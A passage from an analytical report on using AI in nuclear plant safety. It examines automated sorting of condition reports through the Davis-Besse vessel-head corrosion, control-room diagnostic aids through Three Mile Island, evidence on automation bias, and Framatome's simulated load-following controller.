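The factors also describe only one component and one use at a time. A monitor might deserve little scrutiny on any one of 20 minor pumps, but much more if a single error could affect all 20. Plants that use the RISC classes already have to calculate what would happen if all their low-significance components became several times less reliable at once. Applying the same calculation to all the components that one model monitors would show how much a shared error could matter.

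## AI that sorts defect reports, and the Davis-Besse corrosion

Sensors cover only part of a nuclear plant. Workers describe much of the rest in condition reports, which are written notices of anything that looks wrong. According to Reuters Events, these range from broken office chairs to leaks and broken pipes. Software has begun to make some of the decisions about which reports matter. It has no connection to pumps, valves or control rods, but bad decisions about reports can still damage a reactor, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Acid ate through the steel lid of the reactor vessel there while staff filed reports on the residue.

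### A hole in the reactor vessel head

The lid, or head, at Davis-Besse was carbon steel 6.63 inches (17 cm) thick, with a thin stainless-steel liner on the inside. The liner resisted corrosion but was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. Sixty-nine nozzles passed through the head, most of them for control rods. The coolant beneath it contained boric acid, because boron absorbs neutrons and so helps control the chain reaction.

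The nickel-alloy nozzles can crack in hot reactor water. Water that escapes through a crack flashes to steam and leaves boric acid behind. A continuing leak keeps the acid wet, and the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests in which boric acid solutions corroded steel at around 4 inches (10 cm) a year. Dry boric acid does little harm to hot steel, and the plant's staff assumed that any deposits on the head would be dry.

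In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle withdrew their machining tool, and the nozzle tipped sideways. Sound steel would have held it upright. The plant's own investigation, sent to the NRC with Bergendahl's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), describes a cavity about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches wide (17 by 10 to 13 cm). Only the liner remained at the bottom, with an average thickness of about 0.3 inches (8 mm), though the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) gives 3/8 of an inch. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) puts the exposed area of liner at 16.5 square inches (106 square centimetres). At the reactor's operating pressure, the water pushed on it with a force of about 16 tonnes.

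### Six years of warnings

The signs had been accumulating since at least 1996.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Rust-coloured deposits on the head, of which staff could inspect only 50–60% | Staff left the report open for nearly three years, then closed it partly on the assumption that dry acid was harmless |
| 1998 | More red-brown deposits | Staff blamed old leaks from flanges above the head |
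| November 1998 to May 2001 | Boric acid on the coolers for the containment air | Workers cleaned the coolers 28 times |
| 1999 to 2001 | Clogged filters on radiation monitors, which went from monthly changes to one every other day | Staff installed extra air filters and moved a sampling point |
| April 2000 | Large red deposits on the head | Staff filed two reports as "Routine" and washed off part of the deposits |

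Most of the signs had an innocent explanation. The flanges, bolted joints between the nozzles and the control-rod drives, had leaked for years. In October 1998 the plant also altered the pipes from its pressure-relief valves, so any leakage went straight into the containment air. Workers reversed that change in May 1999, but the filters kept clogging, and a laboratory found mostly rust on them. A flange leak couldn't account for the rust, because the escaping water would not have passed over carbon steel. The NRC task force also noted that deposits had grown between 1994 and 1998, although the flanges had almost stopped leaking.

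The refuelling shutdown of April 2000 was the best chance to find the damage. On the inspection videotape, workers talk of "mountains" of boron, and their camera gets stuck in it. A photograph from that shutdown shows deposits on the rim of the head. According to Bergendahl, the plant had planned 30 working hours of cleaning and used 282, but the engineer in charge ran out of time because the head was due back on the vessel during the next shift. Some deposits remained. The written response to one of the two "Routine" reports still said that workers had removed the deposits and seen no damage.

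The plant's investigators wrote that "no collective significance was recognized" in the separate signs. The NRC was harsher. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the agency told the operator, FirstEnergy, that its attitude had been that nozzle cracking "can't happen", rather than that it was merely unlikely.

### The postponed inspection and the risk of core damage

In spring 2001, some nozzles at Oconee, a plant of similar design in South Carolina, turned out to have cracks running around their circumference, which could let a nozzle break off. The NRC asked the most susceptible plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown in spring 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. In slides reproduced by the advocacy group NIRS (2002), the NRC rated it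 "likely" that one of the plant's three barriers was already degraded.

FirstEnergy later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC while arguing for the delay. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

In a 2005 analysis, the NRC estimated that the plant's faults added 0.006, or about 1 in 170, to the probability of core damage in the year before the discovery. The NRC classes an added probability of at least 1 in 1,000,000 as an accident precursor, and one of at least 1 in 1,000 as a significant precursor. The slides that NIRS reproduced list the plant's normal risk as 0.000066 a year, so the added risk was about 90 times as large.

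Most of the total comes from one sequence. The head fails and opens a large break, to which the NRC gave a probability of 0.03 for the year. Emergency pumps inject stored water, then have to recirculate the water that has collected in a sump at the bottom of the containment. Loose paint and insulation clog the sump's screen (0.2), and operators fail to restore the flow (0.8):

0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

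The sump problem and a weakness in the high-pressure injection pumps were separate latent failures that coincided with the corrosion by chance. With a normal sump and normal pumps, the damaged head alone would still have added more than 1 in 10,000 to the probability of core damage. These figures also depend on expert estimates of how fast the cavity could have grown. The plant's investigation concluded that the head, as workers found it, would not have been expected to burst.

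### The tools that now handle such warnings

Nuclearn sells software that codes and screens condition reports. Its web page *Backlogs are risk* estimates the time saved using figures of about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes to screen each one manually, and automatic screening of about half. That comes to five hours a day, or roughly one full-time job. Accounts of the product's use also mention a higher share screened automatically, 87% of more than 38,000 reports. The page's title is a fair argument for the software, because a serious report can also go unread in a backlog.

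Atomic Canyon's NIVA assistant uses retrieval models called FERMI, which learned nuclear vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of NRC records. Models of this type convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "rust on filter" can then find a report that mentions only "brown particulate". A language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages, with citations the user can check. According to World Nuclear News, NIVA's platform, Neutron, can also connect to a plant's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

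Nuclear Engineering International reports that the next product, a troubleshooting assistant with a pilot planned for late 2026, will take staff step by step through equipment problems and suggest what may have failed. The magazine also describes the earlier installation at California's Diablo Canyon plant as proof that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but field use can show only that nobody noticed such an error in the questions people happened to ask.

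In AI-assisted weld inspection, a probe sends ultrasound into the metal and records the echoes, a model marks the parts of the record that might show a crack, and a qualified analyst reviews them. Safety depends largely on whether the analyst still looks at the unmarked parts. In the conventional examination at Davis-Besse in 2002, the first ultrasonic scan likewise flagged possible cracks in six nozzles, and follow-up work confirmed them in five. But the scan was meant to find cracks in the nozzles, and workers discovered the cavity in the surrounding steel only after they had machined away part of a nozzle. A model trained to mark nozzle cracks could mark every one correctly and still miss a cavity like this.

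### How many serious reports a sorter could bury

Suppose that a plant produces N reports a year, that a share s of them are serious, and that the sorter files a fraction m of the serious ones as routine without anyone reading them. The number it buries is:

B = N × s × m

At 40 reports a day, N is 14,600. The values of s and m below are assumptions, chosen to show the range.

| Miss rate | 1% of reports serious (146 a year) | 0.1% serious (about 15 a year) |
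|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 buried a year | 1 buried every 7 years |
| 5% | 7 a year | 1 every 16 months |
| 10% | 15 a year | 1 or 2 a year |

Nuclearn advertises "unmatched accuracy" in *Purpose-Built AI for Nuclear's Daily Workflows*, but overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many serious reports a sorter misses. If 1% of reports are serious, a sorter that files every report as routine is 99% accurate but misses all the serious ones.

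Measuring the miss rate takes time. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, a plant would have to run about 300 known serious reports through the sorter without a miss. Collecting that many would take two years if 1% of reports are serious and 20 years if 0.1% are. Spot checks can easily overlook serious reports. If the sorter automatically files half the year's reports and seven of those are serious, an engineer who rereads a random 5% of the filed reports, or 365, has only a 30% chance of finding any of the seven.

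Missing one report need not lead to damage, because a real defect tends to produce more reports. But a sorter that misses one report of a leak is likely to miss others, because they use similar words. If it classifies "boric acid on head" as routine once, it will probably do so every time. If the sorter missed each report independently 10% of the time, it would miss six reports of the same leak only once in a million cases. The actual chance is probably higher because the misses are unlikely to be independent.

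The sorter could learn that mistake from the plant's own records. Developers commonly train classifiers on past decisions, and at Davis-Besse those decisions were wrong. The plant's archive held boric acid reports labelled "Routine", closed with reassuring explanations and followed by years of normal operation. A model trained on that archive would have scored well on the usual test, which measures agreement with the plant's own screeners.

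### From a text error to physical damage

Besides misfiling reports, a text tool can do harm by introducing errors into work orders. Suppose a language model drafts a work order for the bolts on a flange and copies a torque of 100 newton-metres as 100 foot-pounds. The worker applies 36% too much torque, which may stretch or crack the bolts. The opposite error leaves the joint loose enough to leak. Davis-Besse had a comparable case without AI. In 1998, staff found that a valve on the reactor coolant system had lost two nuts. Someone had fitted carbon steel nuts instead of stainless steel ones, and boric acid from a small leak had corroded them away.

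An AI tool can also repeat a human error and cite its source correctly. In 1992, Davis-Besse engineers concluded that the containment air coolers would still work in an accident when coated with boric acid. The NRC task force found that the engineers had assumed winter conditions and had no calculations or tests to support parts of their argument. Staff relied on this evaluation when the coolers began fouling again in 1998. An assistant with access to the plant's files could quote and cite the evaluation accurately, but checking the citation would not show whether the engineering was sound.

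The false statement of 2000 would have been even harder to detect. One record described the head as clean and undamaged, and the work order for the cleaning described the job as "performed without deviations". The videotape contradicted both, but a model summarizing the plant's history for the next shutdown would have had two official documents that agreed.

The remaining safeguard is the person who reviews the AI's output. At Davis-Besse, a supervisor signed off on one of the reports from 2000 even though the response did not address the problem. AI could make such lapses more common, since a reviewer who has approved hundreds of good drafts has little reason to read the next one closely. Experiments on over-reliance in control rooms are also relevant to this problem.

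These routes are hypothetical, and most would end in equipment damage or repair costs. Core damage would require further failures, such as the clogged sump. A single AI that sorts all of a plant's reports has the same weakness as a single monitor for all its pumps, since it could underrate both a leak in the vessel head and debris near the sump.

### Guerra and Khlaaf's objection

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, oppose any use of language models for nuclear safety documents. They focus on licensing, in which an operator shows a regulator that a plant is safe. They argue that the documents exist to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it, whereas companies present the paperwork as a bottleneck that AI can clear. An engineer who works out why a pump will survive an earthquake learns where the argument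 is weak, but may not learn this by editing a finished draft.

They also argue that a model's text can be convincing and still contain subtle errors or omissions, and that people tend to trust automated output. Reviewing carefully enough to overcome that tendency could take longer than writing the document. They cite a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, and tests in which leading models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly.

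That evidence is out of date, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and the tests used models from 2024, both far behind those of late 2026. The factual questions also tested what a model could answer from its training alone, whereas NIVA looks up documents before it answers. But the argument about understanding doesn't depend on error rates, because reading even a flawless draft gives a person less practice in reasoning about the plant than writing one.

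Answering a condition report is also safety analysis, on a smaller scale. At Davis-Besse, the analysis was deciding why the filters contained rust, and the written response only recorded it. But Davis-Besse also shows that people can write these responses without understanding the problem. In 1993, a group of plant owners submitted a safety evaluation that warned that a leaking nozzle could corrode the reactor head and predicted that inspectors would see the deposits in time. The NRC task force found that Davis-Besse engineers and managers generally did not know about the predicted corrosion, and one engineer had never read the evaluation. A good search tool might have shown it to them.

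The industry replies that experts remain in charge. Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, told Axios that the purpose is to help workers do more, never to replace them. According to Nuclear Engineering International, citations will let engineers check the troubleshooting assistant's advice against plant records before they touch any equipment. This answer is reasonable for a search tool, where the user has asked a question and wants a correct answer, but it is weaker for automatic sorting. Nuclearn's estimate counts 15 minutes saved on each automatically screened report, and a plant saves all of that time only if nobody reads the report.

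### Would AI have caught Davis-Besse?

By the end of 1999, the plant's files contained enough evidence to justify a close inspection of the reactor head. They recorded rust on the filters, rust-coloured boric acid from an air cooler, a higher leak rate than in earlier years and coloured deposits on the head. The reports came from different systems and went to different people. A semantic search could have grouped them in seconds, and a current language model could probably have identified that flange leaks did not explain the rust.

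Sources disagree on whether that would have been early enough. The plant's investigators thought it unclear whether linking the signs would have led to the cavity in time to prevent significant damage. John Grobe, an NRC official, said that earlier identification would have prevented damage on the scale found, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For a warning during the April 2000 shutdown, Grobe's view seems the better one. At 4 inches a year, acid takes about 20 months to go through 6.63 inches of steel, and the cavity was discovered 23 months after that shutdown. If the corrosion was that fast, most of it happened after the shutdown, and if it was slower, inspectors could already have found part of the cavity in April 2000.

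The investigators, though, knew in hindsight which reports belonged together, while a program would have to find them among all the others. A year's 14,600 reports form about 107 million pairs. A program that wrongly linked only one pair in a million would produce about 107 false leads a year, or two a week. Engineers could manage that number, but they would have to weigh each lead against other explanations as plausible as the relief-valve pipes were in early 1999.

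Some of the evidence was also outside the text, on videotapes, in photographs and on inspection checklists that staff did not always complete or keep. AI that can analyse images might have used the tapes if somebody had loaded them. A retrospective test would be worthwhile, using Davis-Besse's records up to April 2000 mixed with records from plants whose vessel heads were sound. It would be hard to run fairly, because the accident is so well documented that current models have almost certainly learned about it in training. That knowledge is an advantage in daily use, because an engineer who describes red boric acid to NIVA today should get Davis-Besse among the results. That knowledge would help less with a form of damage that no plant has yet reported.

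The larger obstacle was that people at Davis-Besse already knew much of this. Staff immediately recognized the clogged filters as a sign of a coolant leak, and engineers searched for the source in 1999 and 2000. Managers put off cutting larger inspection openings in the structure around the head, accepted incomplete cleaning and argued for a later inspection. An AI alert would have been one more report in the same system, and the same managers would have decided what to do about it. It would have had more force if a rule had required cleaning and inspecting the head before restart whenever the cause of an alert was still unknown.

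After 2002, the NRC ordered plants with susceptible heads to examine the nozzles by methods that can find cracks before they leak. In 2010, one of these inspections found cracked nozzles at Davis-Besse again, this time before they had caused a similar cavity.

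## AI advice in the control room, and Three Mile Island

Control-room operators may have only minutes to interpret their readings, whereas engineers at Davis-Besse had years to work out why rust was clogging their filters. At Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, operators misread their panel for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The reactor had tripped within seconds, and the emergency pumps had started automatically. Researchers are now building AI to help with this kind of diagnosis. The accident is a hard test of the idea because two instruments gave the operators misleading readings, and an AI aid would probably have received the same signals.

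### The first hours of the accident

The account in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the President's Commission, starts at 36 seconds past 4 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators began to stop. The turbine shut down, and the reactor coolant warmed and expanded because it could no longer shed its heat. The rising pressure opened a relief valve on the pressurizer, a tank of steam and water that sets the pressure in the coolant loop. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically.

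The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open, and coolant drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light on the panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators assumed that the valve had shut, but the light reflected the command to the valve rather than its position.

About 100 alarms went off within minutes. One operator, Craig Faust, later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave no useful information. In a second fault, emergency pumps were running to supply the steam generators, but a valve on each of the two lines was closed, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this. Faust opened the valves after eight minutes. The commission concluded that the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome.

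Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started two high-pressure injection pumps, which poured about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute into the loop. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed the water level in the core, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, which was rising. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure is hard to control without a cushion of steam. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, Edward Frederick shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons (380 litres) a minute.

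The level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressurizer, so water moved up into it while the rest of the loop emptied. About a minute after Frederick's decision, the coolant began to boil, and steam bubbles in the reactor pushed more water into the pressurizer.

In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons (121,000 litres) of coolant escaped, more than a third of the loop's capacity, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps delivered about three times the average leak rate at full flow, while the throttled pump delivered less than a third of the leak rate. More injection would also have raised the pressure and the leak rate, but the commission concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the pumps on.

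| Time | Sign or event | What the operators did |
|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the containment sump | Did not recognize a coolant leak |
| 4:20 | High neutron readings, a sign of steam in the core | Did not recognize the cause |
| First two hours | Pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F (141 °C); a procedure gave 200 °F (93 °C) as the sign of an open valve | Blamed an old, slight leak and leftover heat |
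| About 5:00 | Coolant pumps shook because they were pumping steam | Stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 |
| 6:22 | Leak stopped | Closed a backup valve |
| 6:48 | As much as two-thirds of the core stood above the water | Restarted one coolant pump at 6:54, for 19 minutes |
| 7:20 | Alarm for high radiation in the containment | Restored full injection, for only 18 minutes |

*Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, says the accident damaged all the fuel. Some of the hot fuel rods shattered when colder water reached them.

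As at Davis-Besse, most of the signs had an innocent explanation, but the combination of a high pressurizer level and low pressure was much harder to explain. George Kunder, a plant superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, told the commission that he had never seen the two together.

### Aids for diagnosis

Software that helps operators diagnose plant faults is older than the current wave of AI. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at Norway's Halden project, in a full-scope simulator of a pressurized-water reactor. Operators made better diagnoses with DISKET, a Japanese program that applied rules written by experts.

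Current proposals for AI in the control room include filtering alarms. Bye thinks even a language model might do this to supplement the operators' own analysis, because operators often read alarms as a pattern.

Other programs diagnose the fault. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a Korean design that helps operators choose the right procedure for an abnormal event. Its screen shows the most likely event and whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. Operators can ask for the other candidates with confidence levels, the reasons for the diagnosis, the time left before a trip, and detailed checks on whether the sensors are working properly.

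Cho and Lee acknowledge that such models can behave unpredictably in scenarios outside their training and can give wrong answers when instruments are faulty, so their design sensibly offers several candidates. But the alternatives and the detailed sensor checks appear only on request, so a busy operator may see just one answer. They describe the interface design but report no test with operators.

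In Argonne's aid, by contrast, a program called PRO-AID identifies the fault from plant data and physics-based models, and a language model helps explain the result, according to Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Dividing the work this way limits the mistakes the language model can make.

### A language model reading live data

A language model has read live data from a test rig at Texas A&M University. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the rig, which has three connected loops of fluid warmed by electric heaters with a total power of 15.7 kilowatts. The rig contains no nuclear fuel, and a motor-driven rod imitates a control rod. A digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment, forecasts how the rig would behave at a different power. A neural network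 trained on about an hour of measurements speeds up the forecasts.

When a user types a question, the program gathers the current readings and the twin's forecast, labels them in plain language and sends them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model's instructions include temperature limits of 80 °C for the loops and 200 °C for the heaters. The model has no tools to run calculations or check a sensor.

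In the published test, the rig was idle at about 26 °C. The user asked what would happen if demand rose to 1.89 kilowatts of electricity, a notional figure because the rig has no generator. The twin predicted 5.33 kilowatts of heating and heater temperatures of about 90 °C. GPT-4o treated this prediction as the state the idle rig should already be in. It reported that power was "significantly lower than expected" and that the heaters were not working at the required level. Nothing in the test suggests a fault, but in a control room the same answer could send an operator looking for one during an upset.

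The model did quote the temperature limits correctly and advise a gradual change, but Lim and colleagues credit it with more than its printed answer contains. They describe advice to move the rod in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, which the answer doesn't include. They also say it explained why power read zero although the instruments showed 35.78 volts and 0.72 amperes, but the answer mentions neither reading. The product of those readings is about 26 watts, so the power display should have read 0.03 kilowatts instead of 0.00. The discrepancy is tiny, but a diagnostic aid should detect when instruments disagree.

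A larger error was in the forecast itself, which put electrical output at 1,096 watts, 42% below the demand. The text sent to GPT-4o left this number out, so the model couldn't compare it with the demand, and it concluded that the system could meet the demand safely. Today's models are far more capable and would probably not confuse a forecast with a reading, but they would also need the forecast output to make this comparison.

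### The 1979 signals

An alarm filter would have helped Faust, since many of the first alarms were consequences of the lost feedwater and the trip. The sump alarm at 4:11 was much more informative, so a filter would have been useful if it moved that alarm to the top but harmful if it grouped it with the rest.

A diagnosis program's output would have depended on how it used the valve light. If its training simulations always had a correct valve signal, it would have learned that "closed" rules out a leak through the valve. It might also have learned that leaks lower the pressurizer level, as leaks elsewhere in the loop do. The 1979 readings would then have been unlike its training data. A physics-based program would have had a better chance of detecting the leak, because falling pressure during heavy water injection is hard to explain unless water is escaping somewhere.

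A language model would have depended on the signal's label. If an engineer had labelled it "relief valve: closed" instead of "power to relief valve: off", the label would have repeated the panel designer's mistake, and the model would have needed other evidence, such as the hot pipe, to catch it. As with Davis-Besse, a current model would very likely recognize the accident from its training, so its response would tell us little about how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

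An aid that relied on the light could have made the operators more confident in their mistaken belief that the valve was closed. For example, they might have put the chance of an open valve at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, because of the hot pipe. If an aid that is right 94% of the time then reported the valve closed, and they treated the report as independent evidence, they would have lowered the odds to 1 to 141, or a chance of 0.7%. The chance would still have been 10%, because the aid had only repeated what the light indicated.

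*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) draws a similar lesson from the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. Skraaning's list of ways automation fails includes support that misleads operators and automatic systems that hide failures in lower-level equipment.

### Experiments with right and wrong advice

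The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it (an omission error), or act on wrong advice (a commission error). The operators at Three Mile Island made a similar mistake without AI when they trusted an indicator light despite a high temperature reading from a pipe.

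Direct evidence from nuclear control rooms is limited. The NRC says that much of its human factors guidance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defence. Skraaning's slides describe a plan at Halden to test operators one at a time on a small-reactor simulator while the automation fails. The NRC has also revisited two datasets to see how automation and checking affect human reliability. One, from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, covers licensed operators in full-scope simulators, and the other, from Idaho National Laboratory, covers students on simplified ones.

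There are clearer numbers from medicine. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers it fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

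Ohio State University researchers had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses use AI predictions to judge which patients were heading for an emergency. The university's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, while the least accurate ones degraded it by more than 100%, which probably means that people's judgments were reversed. This fits AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, which says that misleading predictions led nurses to misclassify emergencies as routine cases and routine cases as emergencies. The nurses had handled the same routine cases easily without AI.

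*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found weaker deference to AI advice when it compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These seem to be shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so people may have followed a larger share of the incorrect advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, which shows that distrust also leads to mistakes, as it would if a reactor crew ignored a correct warning of a leak.

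Operators who follow wrong advice or reject right advice show what Bye calls miscalibrated trust. Explanations are a common remedy. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people who diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent performed better and trusted it more when it explained its recommendations. But in the Ohio State experiment, performance fell sharply when the prediction was wrong, even when the accompanying data did not support it. Displaying the model's confidence has a similar weakness because a model can assign high confidence to an inaccurate answer, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*.

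Practice with failures helps only partly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated plant with an automated alarm and diagnosis system. Those who experienced missed alarms during training later made fewer omission errors, but they were just as likely as the others to act on a wrong diagnosis. Operators who will use a diagnosis aid therefore probably need training with wrong diagnoses as well as missed alarms.

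Trust can also become outdated. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines aids that lose 5 or 10 percentage points of reliability without any alert. If an aid drops from 90% to 85% correct, a user would need to know the outcome of about 250 pieces of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. A crew will not see that many real emergencies in a career, so a plant would have to test the aid regularly on a simulator.

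Operators can also lose skill gradually over years of monitoring. As one remedy, Bye suggests a "wild idea": a system that gives good and bad advice at random to force operators to think. This would make sense in a training simulator, but in a real emergency it would deliberately create the hazard it was meant to prevent.

### How accurate an aid has to be

THERP, a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983, estimates the chance that a crew has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event at 10% after 10 minutes, 1% after 20, 0.1% after 30 and 0.01% after 60. If the crew must make the right diagnosis within 20 minutes, an aid that saved them 10 minutes would cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.1%, which is a strong argument for good advice. But the estimates are for crews with usable instruments, and the crew at Three Mile Island still had the wrong diagnosis after two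 hours.

SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory published for the NRC in 2005, adjusts the chance of a wrong diagnosis for the quality of the instruments. The chance starts at 1%. A good interface halves it to 0.5%, a poor one multiplies it by 10, to 10%, and a missing or misleading one multiplies it by 50, to 50%.

These multipliers were not made for AI, but they allow a rough calculation. Let h be the crew's error rate without an aid, r its error rate when the advice is right, and w its error rate when the advice is wrong. If the aid is wrong in a fraction a of cases, the crew's overall error rate is:

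E = (1 − a) × r + a × w

The aid reduces errors only if a is below (h − r)/(w − r).

| Case | h | r | w | Aid must be wrong in fewer than | E if the aid is right 94% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diagnosis, wrong advice counted as a misleading interface | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 1.0% of cases | 3.5% |
| Same, wrong advice counted as a poor interface | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
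| Barely enough time, right advice makes the answer obvious | 10% | 1% | 100% | 9.1% | 6.9% |

Aids are most useful when the crew is likely to fail without them. An aid with 94% accuracy, the figure Bye uses as an example, would more than triple the crew's errors in the first case but cut them by nearly a third in the last, even though SPAR-H treats failure as certain when the advice is wrong and time is short.

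The radiologists' results suggest that 50% is a realistic value for w, since very experienced readers were wrong 54.5% of the time after a wrong suggestion. The cadets' results suggest a lower value. A plant would have to measure w with its own crews.

The value of *a* is harder to find because it has to cover failed sensors and out-of-distribution events, when operators most need help. If the same bad instrument causes both the aid and the crew to err, the benefit shown in the last row may disappear in the accidents that matter most.

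### Protection after a wrong diagnosis

After 1979, the industry rewrote its emergency procedures to depend less on diagnosis. The new, symptom-based procedures tell operators to restore conditions such as adequate water and cooling, even if no one knows what has broken. Before reducing injection, a crew must check several quantities, including how far the coolant is below its boiling point. At Three Mile Island that margin was gone five and a half minutes into the accident, so a modern crew would have had to restore the flow about a minute after Frederick cut it.

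Cho and Lee's program works earlier, when operators choose among procedures for particular abnormal events. A wrong choice may turn a small upset into a trip, after which operators switch to the symptom-based procedures. Those procedures would offer less protection if AI also advised on them or wrote them. *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) describes an agent that handled an abnormal boron concentration and generated a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. If one model supplies both the diagnosis and the procedure, the procedure is no longer an independent check on the diagnosis.

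Independent displays provide another check. Modern plants can measure the water level in the reactor vessel, which the 1979 crew could not. Chen, Dinh and colleagues (2022), in *Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip*, examined how software could make such displays mislead operators, using an approximate model of the Korean APR1400 design. The design's level sensors contain small heaters, and a sensor in steam grows hotter than one in water. If a software error set the heater power too low, a sensor in steam could appear to be under water. The same error would affect four of the five main calculations and their alarms.

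The analysis assumed that the display system's two redundant divisions run identical software, and it identified 28 software failures that could affect both at once. The APR1400 also has a separate information system built on a different platform, and an analogue display for the most important readings. These backups protect against a faulty AI aid only if operators check them. An aid that takes its data from the main display system will be consistent with that system even when both are wrong.

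A second operator helps if that person reaches a judgment independently. If two people each have a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis and work independently, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If the second depends heavily on the first's judgment, THERP's formula gives a probability of (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 50%, that the second is wrong when the first is. Both are then wrong in 0.5% of cases, about 50 times as often. Two operators who read the same advice may be closer to this heavy dependence than to independence.

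At Three Mile Island, someone new to the problem may have prompted the crew to stop the leak. Leland Rogers, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer, asked by telephone whether the backup valve was shut. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew closed the valve because they could think of nothing else to do. Small-reactor designs may leave fewer people to ask such questions. *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026), from the Swedish regulator SSM, notes that high levels of automation are often given as a reason for needing fewer operators, and that no reliable data yet exist on the subject.

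AI advice does not stop automatic safety systems from starting. The injection pumps at Three Mile Island started when they should have. But operators can stop or throttle such pumps, and they need to be able to, because unnecessary injection can fill the pressurizer and damage its relief valves. A plant could allow an AI aid to recommend starting or continuing emergency cooling, but never reducing it. Bad advice could still cause unneeded injection and equipment damage, but the aid could not recommend reducing cooling, the step that uncovered the core in 1979.

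## Framatome's learned controller for following demand

Unlike an AI aid that only recommends emergency cooling to the crew, a learned controller takes actions itself. The French reactor company Framatome helped develop one for the routine job of keeping a pressurized-water reactor steady while its power follows grid demand. The developers have tested it only on a simulator. On average it performed almost as well as the best available method, but in some runs it took the simulated reactor past an operating limit.

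Most nuclear plants run at full power whenever they can. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, so some of them have to reduce their output when demand falls. EDF, which runs the reactors, reports in its *Etude sur la modulation* (2026) that a reactor can go from full power to 20% in about 30 minutes. By 2024, solar power had added a midday dip in reactor output to the traditional one at night. In 2025, running reactors below their available power, including short shutdowns, reduced the fleet's output by 33 terawatt-hours, nearly what four 1,000-megawatt reactors could produce in a year. EDF expects the reduction to reach 42.5 terawatt-hours in 2028, although the *Bilan du premier semestre 2026* (2026) from RTE, the French grid operator, reports less load-following in the first half of 2026.

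### Xenon, boron and control rods

A change in power disturbs the core for hours afterwards, mainly because of xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Most of it comes from iodine-135, a product of fission that decays into xenon with a half-life of 6.6 hours. The xenon disappears in two ways. It decays, with a half-life of 9.1 hours, and it turns into a harmless form when it absorbs a neutron. In simplified form, the equation in Framatome's simulator is:

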